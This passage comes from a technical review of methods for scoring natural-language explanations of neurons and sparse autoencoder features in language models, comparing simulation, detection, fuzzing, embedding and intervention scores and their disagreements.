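The correlations here are rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so a fall from 1 to 0.71 appears as a drop of 0.146. Balanced accuracy works well for a neuron that is active half the time but becomes useless for one that is active on one input in a thousand. The 0.001 threshold is arbitrary, but a smaller one would only move the failure to rarer neurons, because the loss approaches zero as neurons become rarer.

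Adding random labels is a crude model of a broad explanation, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on image-classification neurons with real categories, replacing each correct concept with the smallest category that contains it. The same metrics passed and failed as with random labels. But balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, compared with none under random labels, probably because many of the real categories were more than twice as large as the concept. They call the two versions "essentially identical", which is true of which metrics passed but too strong for balanced accuracy.

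Their other experiment used neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones, again by AUPRC, where random guessing gives about 0:

| Metric | Average AUPRC of its ranking |
|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 0.877 |
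| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 |
| AUROC | 0.765 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 |

The sampling alone accounts for the gap between 0.877 and 0.661. In the top-and-random version, 25 inputs came from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 from the whole set. Correlation on such a sample behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 for some of OpenAI's neuron explanations that had very high simulation scores.

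Balanced accuracy finishes only slightly behind F1 here, despite failing the extra-labels test. This is probably because most wrong candidates in this experiment describe something unrelated, which almost any metric can reject. The extra-labels test is more relevant to explanations that are nearly right. Final-layer neurons may also differ from hidden ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on this ranking. Even a metric that passes both tests can be poor. Cosine similarity passed both, but its ranking collapsed when they added 1 to every activation, a change with no functional importance. They recommend Pearson correlation instead.

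### From metrics to language-model scores

Oikarinen and colleagues classify OpenAI's simulation score as correlation with top-and-random sampling. They did not test detection or most of the newer scores for language models, so the other rows below are inferred from the formulas.

| Score | Closest metric | Explanations it tends to overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random passages | Correlation, top-and-random | Too broad |
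| Detection with random negatives | Balanced accuracy | Too broad |
| Embedding and surprisal scores | AUROC | Too broad |
| Share of generated sentences that activate the feature | Precision | Too narrow |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' generated against neutral sentences | Mean activation difference | Too narrow |
| Clarity in *FADE* | Inverse AUROC | Too narrow |

Simulation fits the table only loosely, because the simulator predicts single tokens. The inactive tokens in the top passages therefore also serve as negatives, and an explanation like "common words" would score badly. Fuzzing has no clear place in the table, because its wrongly marked tokens come from activating passages. The feature's frequency in the corpus therefore has no direct effect, and the score depends on which tokens are marked. The framework does not cover the intervention score, which is based on the model's output.

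Tests with generated sentences label a sentence as an example of the concept only if a model wrote it to be one, so any comparison text that also contains the concept is mislabeled. Mean activation difference and inverse AUROC are robust to these missing labels, which makes them practical for such tests but insensitive to explanations that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, then combining the two into F1.

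If the mapping is right, we can predict some of the disagreement between scores. A broad explanation of a rare feature should pass detection but fail a test with generated sentences, as "the word *stop*" did in the earlier example. The two tests should agree more often when the feature is dense, because the random negatives include many passages that the explanation wrongly covers.

### Features that never get a score

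Scoring a feature's explanation requires passages that activate the feature, and Paulo and colleagues' main setup uses 140 of them. In their dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were active no more than 200 times, compared with only about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000 for the same model. The larger dictionary's share fell to 15% when measured on the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

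Other protocols have cutoffs of their own:

- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows the simulation procedure of Cunningham and colleagues and skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments. That is a minimum frequency of 0.04%.
- *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* aimed for 250 active features per condition. A random draw of 300 was enough for Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, but for the Swiss model Apertus the draw had to be 2,000.

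The average over the features that have scores may be higher or lower than the average over the whole dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries both average 0.76 on detection, but 30% of the features in the first and 10% in the second have no score. If the missing scores could be anything from 0.5 to 1, the full average is between 0.68 and 0.83 for the first dictionary and between 0.73 and 0.78 for the second, so either could have the higher full average.

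Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) dealt with part of this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write text resembling a feature's activating examples and measured how often the feature was active on it, which they call sensitivity. To compare dictionaries of 65,000 to 1 million features fairly, they weighted the features so that every dictionary had the same distribution of feature frequencies, and their main results held up. Averages of explanation scores could use the same correction.

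However, weighting cannot restore features that were already excluded. Tian and colleagues required 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, which removed rare features. They also removed features that often stayed inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This second filter excluded 51% of the features in the smallest dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so as dictionaries grow, the comparison relies more on features that need little context.

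Researchers could also generate activating text instead of searching for it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such text from a feature's direction alone. With eight attempts per feature, the model's text activated 89% of the SAE features they tested, and for 30% its best text activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus. But an explainer given these texts described the features less well than one given passages from the corpus.

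### Harder negatives

For the features that do get a score, the obvious remedy is to choose negatives that a broad explanation would wrongly accept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much the choice of negatives matters. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on eight models and tested 100 randomly chosen active features from each. One language model explained the features, and another judged whether they were active in up to 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature. In the harder version of the test, the non-activating passages came from places where a feature with a similar decoder direction was active.

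AUROC fell for all eight models when harder negatives replaced random ones. With Qwen2.5-32B as explainer and Mistral Small as scorer, it went from 0.833 to 0.675 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.753 to 0.677 for GPT-2. Gemma 2 9B dropped from first to a tie for fourth, just behind GPT-2, but the order hardly changed when the two language models swapped roles. Many of the scores with harder negatives lie within 0.01 of each other, so with 100 features per model the reordering may be mostly noise. The overall decline is much more convincing, and it means a good part of the original scores came from telling the feature's passages apart from unrelated text.

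Harder negatives could also reduce the number of negatives needed to estimate precision. If a search for the rare feature found 1,000 similar but non-activating passages, including all 100 of the wrongly accepted ones, a random 100 of these would contain about ten wrongly accepted passages, each representing ten in the corpus. The estimated precision would be close to the true 0.5, with 100 negatives instead of 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues make the general point that uneven sampling is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it. Without the correction, the score describes only performance on difficult cases. Even with it, the estimate will be too high if the search misses some wrongly accepted passages.

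*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a different test, discrimination scoring. For each feature, a program finds the *k* others with the most similar activation patterns, measured by IoU. It then draws *m* pairs of passages for each, and a judge rates how well the explanation fits each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the activating passage gets the higher rating. This takes 2*km* ratings per feature, or 200 if *k* and *m* are both 10. Paulo and colleagues' detection test uses as many passages but puts five into each prompt.

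Another correction, which needs no further calls to the judge, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same explanation. In one existing set of explanations, 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns", so each of their scores would be divided by 101. This seems too severe, because some of those features may really respond to plural nouns and so have no better explanation.

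Some harder negatives are also unfair because they closely resemble texts that activate the feature. When Tian and colleagues gave human raters 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, the raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples. No short explanation could exclude such texts without also excluding many that do activate the feature, so a low score would reflect an unreliable feature as well as a poor explanation. This problem may be worse for larger dictionaries, since their features tend to have closer neighbors from which to draw the negatives.

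Human tests can use harder negatives too. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each evaluated 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar one that did not activate it.

### Measurements of frequency and density

Few studies have directly measured how explanation scores vary with how often a feature activates. We can calculate how a given mistake affects the score, but rare and dense features may also differ in how easy they are to explain.

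The clearest result comes from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of biological molecules rather than a language model. A judge saw four inputs that activated a feature and one intruder, and had to identify the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Almost no features in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable, so the main analysis focused on a lower band. It is uncertain whether the same holds for text.

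Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between frequency and sensitivity across 2,061 features from a dictionary of 1 million for Gemma 2 2B. But sensitivity is a property of the feature and doesn't involve an explanation, and their filters had already removed the rarest features.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed that dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something in the model and are not only a by-product of training. These features are hard to interpret from their activations alone. Sun and colleagues removed the part of the model's state that the dense features represent and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, whereas removing an equally large set of ordinary features did not have this effect.

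Several kinds of dense feature are a poor fit for standard scoring:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. A short excerpt may not show where the text began.
- Some promote or suppress tokens with a certain first letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. An output-based explanation can be short and accurate here even when the activating text has no obvious theme.
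- Some help regulate how certain the model is about the next token. The tokens they promote are usually meaningless, so neither the activating text nor a list of promoted tokens reveals their role.

Detection has another problem with dense features. If activations were independent across tokens, a feature active on 10% of tokens would be active at least once in 97% of 32-token passages. Few passages would remain as negatives, and those would probably be unusual texts.

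There is even less direct evidence on how frequency affects steering. The intervention score uses only activating prompts, so it does not have the class imbalance that distorts detection. Frequency could still affect the score if rare and dense features tend to be of different kinds. The most relevant experiment is Sun and colleagues' work on dense features that seem to represent whatever the current topic is. In one text, a pair of these features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

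The experiment steered Gemma 2 2B toward one feature of a pair, and a language model judged which of the two features' activating examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. A fixed explanation would probably get a low intervention score for these features even though steering works. The experiment had no comparison group of rare features, so it cannot show whether density itself lowers steering scores.

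## Correlation studies: where simulation, detection and fuzzing part ways

Paulo and colleagues measured how often scores disagree on real explanations by computing five input-based scores for the same 800 explanations. These described features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, in dictionaries of 131,000 features. All five scores used the same mix of passages as their detection test, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Simulation is usually scored on only a handful of top and random passages, and this difference might otherwise have explained much of the disagreement.

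The chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for simulation, detection and fuzzing, and the version without chat training was the scorer for surprisal. The Spearman correlations were:

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | | | |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | | |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

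The Pearson correlations differ from these by at most 0.02, so a few extreme scores are probably not responsible for the pattern.

A rank correlation is easier to picture as a rate of disagreement. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, fuzzing and simulation would rank two randomly chosen explanations in opposite orders about 22% of the time. The rate would be about 35% for simulation and detection, and about 45% for simulation and surprisal. Unrelated scores would disagree 50% of the time.

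### Tokens and passages

Paulo and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that the scorer has to identify the active tokens in simulation and fuzzing, but only has to recognize activating passages in detection, embedding and surprisal. This fits most of the table. The three passage-level scores correlate at 0.62 to 0.79 with one another, but only at 0.15 to 0.44 with simulation.

Fuzzing correlates about as well with detection as with simulation. The correlation between simulation and detection is 0.44, but holding the fuzzing score constant gives a partial correlation of −0.24. Among explanations with equal fuzzing scores, those that do better on detection therefore tend to do slightly worse on simulation. This would happen if fuzzing scores depended on both naming the right tokens and describing the right contexts, since an explanation that was weaker on one would have to be stronger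 on the other to reach the same score. The format may also contribute, because fuzzing and detection use the same model, nearly the same prompt and the same yes-or-no answers.

Chen gives a formula that separates the two kinds of success within a simulation score:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here *r*<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted average activations, and *r*<sub>w</sub> is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting those averages, so *r*<sub>w</sub> depends only on which tokens stand out within a passage. Differences between passages account for a share η² of the variance in the real activations and η̂² of the variance in the predictions. Since *r*<sub>b</sub> and η̂ cannot exceed 1, recognizing the right passages can contribute at most η to the score.

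For a sparse feature this ceiling is low. Suppose there are 200 passages of 32 tokens, where 100 contain one active token each, all equally strong, and 100 contain none. Then η is 0.13, which is the score of a simulator that predicts a uniformly high value throughout the activating passages and zero elsewhere. The same knowledge would give a perfect detection score. A simulator that finds every active token but also marks one wrong token in each non-activating passage has a correlation of 0.70. A detection scorer that made the same mistakes would accept all 200 passages and score 0.5.

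Chen's measurements on 49 GPT-2 features are consistent with this. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, as the scorer, and cut the passages so that position did not help identify the active token. The simulation score averaged 0.331, of which 0.285 came from differences within passages and 0.045 from differences between them.

However, the balance can shift with the sample. In 400 of OpenAI's neuron tests, which mix top and random passages, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. A simulator could have scored 0.160 without any skill at picking out tokens, so low simulation scores on such samples are weak evidence about whether an explanation identifies the right token.

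### Four disagreements

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the differences with four features. One has a fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Its explanation describes verbs that connect a subject with further information, typically in formal or descriptive writing. The feature is active on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer accepted this example when the word was marked but rejected it when the passage had no marks. It also wrongly accepted a sentence in which a neuroscientist "calls the research" a tour de force.

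As with "the word *is*" earlier, high fuzzing with low detection suggests that the explanation identifies the right kind of word but is too vague about the context. Improving it would mean finding what the activating contexts share. The verb follows "this" in both published activating passages, which may be a clue, though two passages are very little evidence.

A feature for web addresses has a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. Its explanation is "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", the settings after the question mark in an address. A fuzzing scorer sees either a marked piece of a link or marked words that are almost certainly not part of one, so the choice is easy. A simulator has to decide which part of the link activates the feature, with little help from the explanation.

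An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of the 32-token passages contain a 20-token address with one active token, and the simulator predicts the same positive value for every token in the address and zero everywhere else. The correlation is 0.19, even though the simulator has located every address correctly. So when an explanation scores high on fuzzing and low on simulation, it may identify the right stretch of text without saying where in it the feature is active. How serious this is depends on how precise the explanation needs to be.

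For a feature that is active on "plus", the explanation scores 0.73 with simulation and 0.43 with embedding. It describes logical operators and conjunctions used to add or contrast information, while the activating passages are about construction costs, potato bread and a comic-book artist. The embeddings of these passages have little similarity to that of a description of grammar, so the low score mostly reflects the embedding method's difficulty with grammar.

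The simulation score may be too high for the same explanation. One passage mentions the cost of a unit, "plus installation and construction costs". The simulator correctly marked "plus" and left "and" unmarked, although "and" is also a conjunction. It seems to have applied the explanation more narrowly than the wording justifies, and another scorer might not have guessed right.

The last feature has the opposite profile, with an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Its explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression. Most of the activating passages mention motion, so the embedding model ranks them well. But in a passage about a business that has three months "to close down", the simulator missed that phrase and marked "waited" and a later "to" instead. A high embedding score with a low simulation score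 suggests that the explanation has the subject matter right but is almost useless for finding the active token.

These four cases are illustrations, and large gaps between two scores can also arise by chance. Fuzzing is the higher score in two of them, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found it the least reliable of the four scores it tested. The diagnoses are believable because Paulo and colleagues checked the scorer's mistakes in individual passages. The two scores alone would not have shown that the embedding model was at fault for "plus" and that the explanation was at fault for the linking verbs.

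### Changing the scorer

If Llama is simply bad at simulation, its errors could account for some of the low correlations. Paulo and colleagues checked this on 100 features by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator and leaving the other scores as they were:

| Correlation of simulation with | Llama 3.1 70B as simulator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
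| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Every correlation rose by 0.06 to 0.08. A better simulator therefore seems to remove some noise, but it raises simulation's correlations with detection and fuzzing about equally. The gap between those two correlations was 0.38 with Llama and 0.37 with Claude, as expected if the methods differ mainly in what they test.

The sizes of the correlations are less certain. With Llama as the simulator, the correlation with detection was 0.31 on these 100 features and 0.44 on the full set of 800, a larger difference than switching simulators made. Paulo and colleagues expect that Claude would have raised the correlations on the full set too, but the cost of simulation kept them from testing this.

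In an earlier experiment, from July 2024, EleutherAI found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing on GPT-2 features. It treated this as a sanity check and said that simulation was not the ground truth. For explanations written from randomly sampled activating passages, detection and fuzzing did not correlate with each other. The two mostly agreed on the activating passages, so the cause was probably that the scorer, Llama 3 70B, had trouble with wrong marks. A weak scorer can thus make two related tests look unrelated, and the correlation of 0.73 in the later study is specific to its combination of model, scorer and test passages.

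### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgments of 81 explanations. Raters read an explanation beside a passage and chose one of four answers: that the explanation was unrelated to the text, that it was vaguely related, that it was incomplete but present in the text, or that it described the activation of the tokens. They judged 700 passages in all, at least five per explanation, and the human score was the average. The Spearman correlations with it were:

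| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. The correlations separate fuzzing, simulation and detection from the last two scores fairly well, but they are weak evidence for ranking fuzzing above simulation and detection, and no evidence for ranking simulation above detection.

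The task also favored some scores over others. The top answer mentions the activation of the tokens, so raters had reason to look at individual words, as a fuzzing scorer does. They only judged how well a given explanation suited a given passage and did not have to predict anything.

The task also did not require the raters to consider where else the explanation might apply. If they saw only activating passages, their ratings measured only recall, like the human studies that Oikarinen and colleagues criticize. Detection might agree less with people because half of its score depends on rejecting non-activating passages, which the raters were not judging.

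Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, acknowledge that people and models had different tasks in the earlier study. They gave both the same intruder test, as in the Boltz-1 study. The evaluator sees five passages with tokens marked, but no explanation, and picks the one that does not activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose were the human evaluators themselves. On 56 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, their accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

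They also scored explanations of the same features by fuzzing and detection, using F1. The two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.71, close to the value for Gemma. Human accuracy at finding the intruder correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. Fuzzing again had the higher correlation, but the intruder task marks tokens just as fuzzing does. The people saw no explanations, so their accuracy reflects the features themselves. The result suggests that features whose activating passages look alike to people tend to get explanations that score well on fuzzing.

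### Faults of the feature, the explainer and the scorer

A low score can come from a feature with no clear pattern, an explainer that missed the pattern, or a scorer that misapplied a good explanation. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interactive system for telling these cases apart. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, it shows 20 activating passages and three explanations, each from a different model. Each explanation has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, so each feature has nine scores.

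The user first compares features with similar decoder directions. In one pair, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each explanation was accurate, so no score for a single explanation would have revealed that the division between the two features was arbitrary. Kim and colleagues attribute this arbitrary division to the SAE.

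Next, the user decides whether the explanations fit the activating passages and, if they don't, looks for what is missing. If the explanations omit a spelling, word form, topic or tone that the passages share, the fault lies with the explainer. If the passages have no visible pattern and the three explanations disagree, the fault lies with the feature. The user can cross-check this diagnosis against the scores. Kim and colleagues take a low fuzzing score with a high detection score to suggest that the explainer understood the context but overlooked the specific tokens. The explanation "the words *don't* and *won't*" for the "stop" feature would produce this combination.

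There is no category for a faulty scorer. Agreement among the three scores is used instead, on the assumption that different tests will not fail together. But the same Llama model does both the fuzzing and the detection, and it also wrote one of the three explanations, so its misreadings could affect several scores at once. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. An embedding score of 0.43 for the "plus" explanation would lower its average and make the explainer look worse, even though the error came from the embedding model. A more direct test is to keep the explanation fixed and change the scorer, as Paulo and colleagues did with Claude.

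Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours labeling features with the system, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. To check the results, one of the system's developers and a language model built a reference set of 233 features. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, the equally weighted average of F1 over the five categories. A rule based only on decoder similarity and the scores reached 0.36, while the three researchers combined reached 0.62.

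The rule was especially poor at recognizing features with no coherent pattern. It identified 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained. This is probably partly because it accepted explanations with an average score above 0.35, when guessing gives 0.5. Of the three researchers, one ignored the scores, one said they had little influence, and one consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them.

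The advantage of 0.62 over 0.36 needs careful interpretation because each feature in the reference set had a hand-written label from at least one of the researchers. The labels the classifier extended to other features did worse than the rule, scoring 0.23 to 0.29, so the benefit came from people reading the passages. The reference set is also one developer's judgment, made with a model's help, and Kim and colleagues do not present it as ground truth.

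### Which score is right

None of these comparisons shows which score to believe when two differ. A correlation of 0.44 between simulation and detection is equally consistent with a flaw in either score or with both being sound tests of different things. High correlations don't show that the scores are right, because scores can share a bias. Simulation, detection and fuzzing were all biased toward the explanation "the word *stop*" when the test passages contained no stray "stop".

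The correlations also come from comparing explanations of different features. Some features are easy to describe, so their explanations do well on almost any test, which raises the correlation between scores. That doesn't help someone choosing among several explanations of one feature, because two scores could agree closely on which features are easy and still rank different explanations highest for most of them. The 800-explanation study was not designed to measure this.

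Features whose function is known in advance would provide an independent standard, but Oikarinen and colleagues did not include detection or fuzzing by a language model when they ran a test with such neurons. Even with a known answer, the choice of test would depend partly on the purpose. Detection is more relevant for finding passages that activate a feature, and simulation for identifying which word activates it. Neither may be much help for steering the model, since fuzzing and intervention scores have a slight negative correlation in Paulo and colleagues' data.

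## Intervention experiments: input-based scores against effects on the model's output

Tests on neurons and SAE features have mostly found only a weak link between the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the model's output. Input-based scores don't measure that effect, so they may be a poor guide to it.

### OpenAI's neuron explanations

About 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.6% of the total, had explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied its F1 test, described earlier, to 300 of these neurons, chosen at random. Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

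Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. But all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and over such a narrow range the correlation could be small even if the two measures agreed well in general.

The intervention test covered about 80,000 explanations of numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Each concept had tasks that depended on it, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometers. As in the earlier example with the years, a program copied neuron values from one input to another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the first input. It chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, or by how selectively they activated on the concept's tokens.

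On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. They did better on numbers, but still far worse than the neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective activations accounted for 80% of the effect. No single neuron changed the answer by itself on any task.

The winning method was also input-based, since it used only activations. So the experiment suggests that activations contain information about what neurons do and that GPT-4's explanations lost much of it, although the activation method had the advantage of using tokens from the test inputs.

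An accurate explanation can also fail this test. A neuron that was equally active on every year would have the same value for 2000 and 2023, so swapping one value for the other would change nothing, even though "years" would describe the neuron's inputs perfectly. Failing on one task is only partial evidence against an explanation, because the neuron could matter for another task.

### The "reputation" feature

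Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text that activates it is hard to describe simply, because the feature tends to be active where the next word is likely to be about reputation, and a text can lead up to such a word in many ways. Its input-based explanation has a detection score of only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one whose effect on the output is easy to describe.

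If such features are common, some features with low fuzzing scores should have effects that are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing and intervention scores in the same layer and found a slight negative correlation, meaning that features with lower fuzzing scores were on average a little easier to explain by their effects.

Two controls support the intervention score. One replaced the trained dictionary with 131,072 random directions, and the other shuffled the explanations among the real features. Both produced score distributions significantly different from those of real features with their own explanations, and the advantage of real features over random directions grew as steering became stronger.

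However, the two scores are for different explanations, and a smaller explainer wrote the ones for intervention. The negative correlation therefore means that features with easily described inputs tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. It doesn't show whether an explanation that passes fuzzing would fail the intervention test, which one could learn only by giving both tests the same explanation.

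The correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores also depends on the layer. There was little correlation in early layers, because nearly all features had low intervention scores there. There was also little in layer 41, the model's last layer, and Paulo and colleagues don't know why.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately and without natural-language explanations. They started with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to a feature's decoder direction. This gave them the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if no later layer changed its contribution.

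The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while a program raises the feature to a very high value. The score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{clean}}, \qquad P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, *r* is its rank among all tokens and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, *P* is almost the same as *p*.

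Two of the paper's examples show why the distinction between input and output scores matters. A feature in layer 8 of the model has a list full of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Weak and medium steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has a list full of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with this feature at a suitable strength led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

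An explainer that saw only activating text would probably describe the layer 8 feature as "the word *primary*". That description would do well on detection and fuzzing, but it would be wrong as a prediction of the feature's effect, which is to promote what usually comes after "primary". The few features with high values on both scores often behaved similarly. For example, one that responds to "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

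Arad and colleagues measured 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way around, and in between both scores were low. But a low input score only means that the feature responds to different words from those it promotes, so an input-based explanation could still accurately describe the words it responds to.

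The output score helped with choosing features to steer. Without any filter, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. With only the features that had output scores above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. This is partly circular, since the score and the outcome both count the same 20 tokens. A fairer test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text for the intended concept, fluency and obedience to the instructions:

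| Steering Gemma 2 9B (chat-trained) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's figures. Compared with their own rerun of the benchmark, the filter improved the result by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the gain came from rerunning the benchmark, perhaps because they had to sample new instructions or because the judge is unstable.

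### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also used the model's weights. They compared a feature's encoder weights with the model's input vocabulary to see which tokens would activate the feature, and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary to see which tokens it would promote. A feature passed if its top ten tokens were similar both in spelling and in the model's representation, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

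On average, 24% of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B passed the output version of this test, compared with 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The trend across layers is more reliable, because it stayed nearly the same with stricter and looser cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that passed the output version rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. The share that passed the input version started high but was negligible after the first third of the layers. Arad and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma using a different method.

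To check that the features really promoted these tokens, Liu and Deng set 100 passing features per layer to zero and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger for the passing feature than for a matched feature that had failed the test. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones. This is good evidence that the features contribute to those tokens, but not that they can steer the text. A logit increase of 0.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.2, so a token with odds of one in a million would still almost never appear.

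Some features had their main effect on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from other tokens. Liu and Deng identified features that determine which tokens the next layer attends to, and others that make a token more likely to be attended to. Across tests, removing features of the first type changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features did. For the second type, the median ratio ranged from 9 to 37. Neither an explanation based on activating text nor a list of promoted tokens would describe this role. In Gemma, the features that failed the token test tended to play a larger role in attention, so an intervention test based on generated text may underrate many of them.

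### From association to effect

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied a related problem. Researchers often look for the features behind a behavior by checking which activations vary with it, using correlations, rank tests or linear probe coefficients, and then steer or remove the features they find. These methods don't involve explanations, but they rely on the same inference from activations to effects.

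For example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that one such method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's state only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

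Their main quantity is the attribution, the effect that an intervention would have if the model responded to it linearly:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here *H* is the model's state, Δ is the change the intervention makes to it, and *F* is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∇*F* measures how sensitive *F* is to each part of the state, and one backward pass computes it for a prompt. The probe's alternative prediction comes from regressing the answer's log-probability on the feature's activation.

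Guo and colleagues compared the two on eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic:

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Sign of the effect correct, gradient | Sign of the effect correct, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

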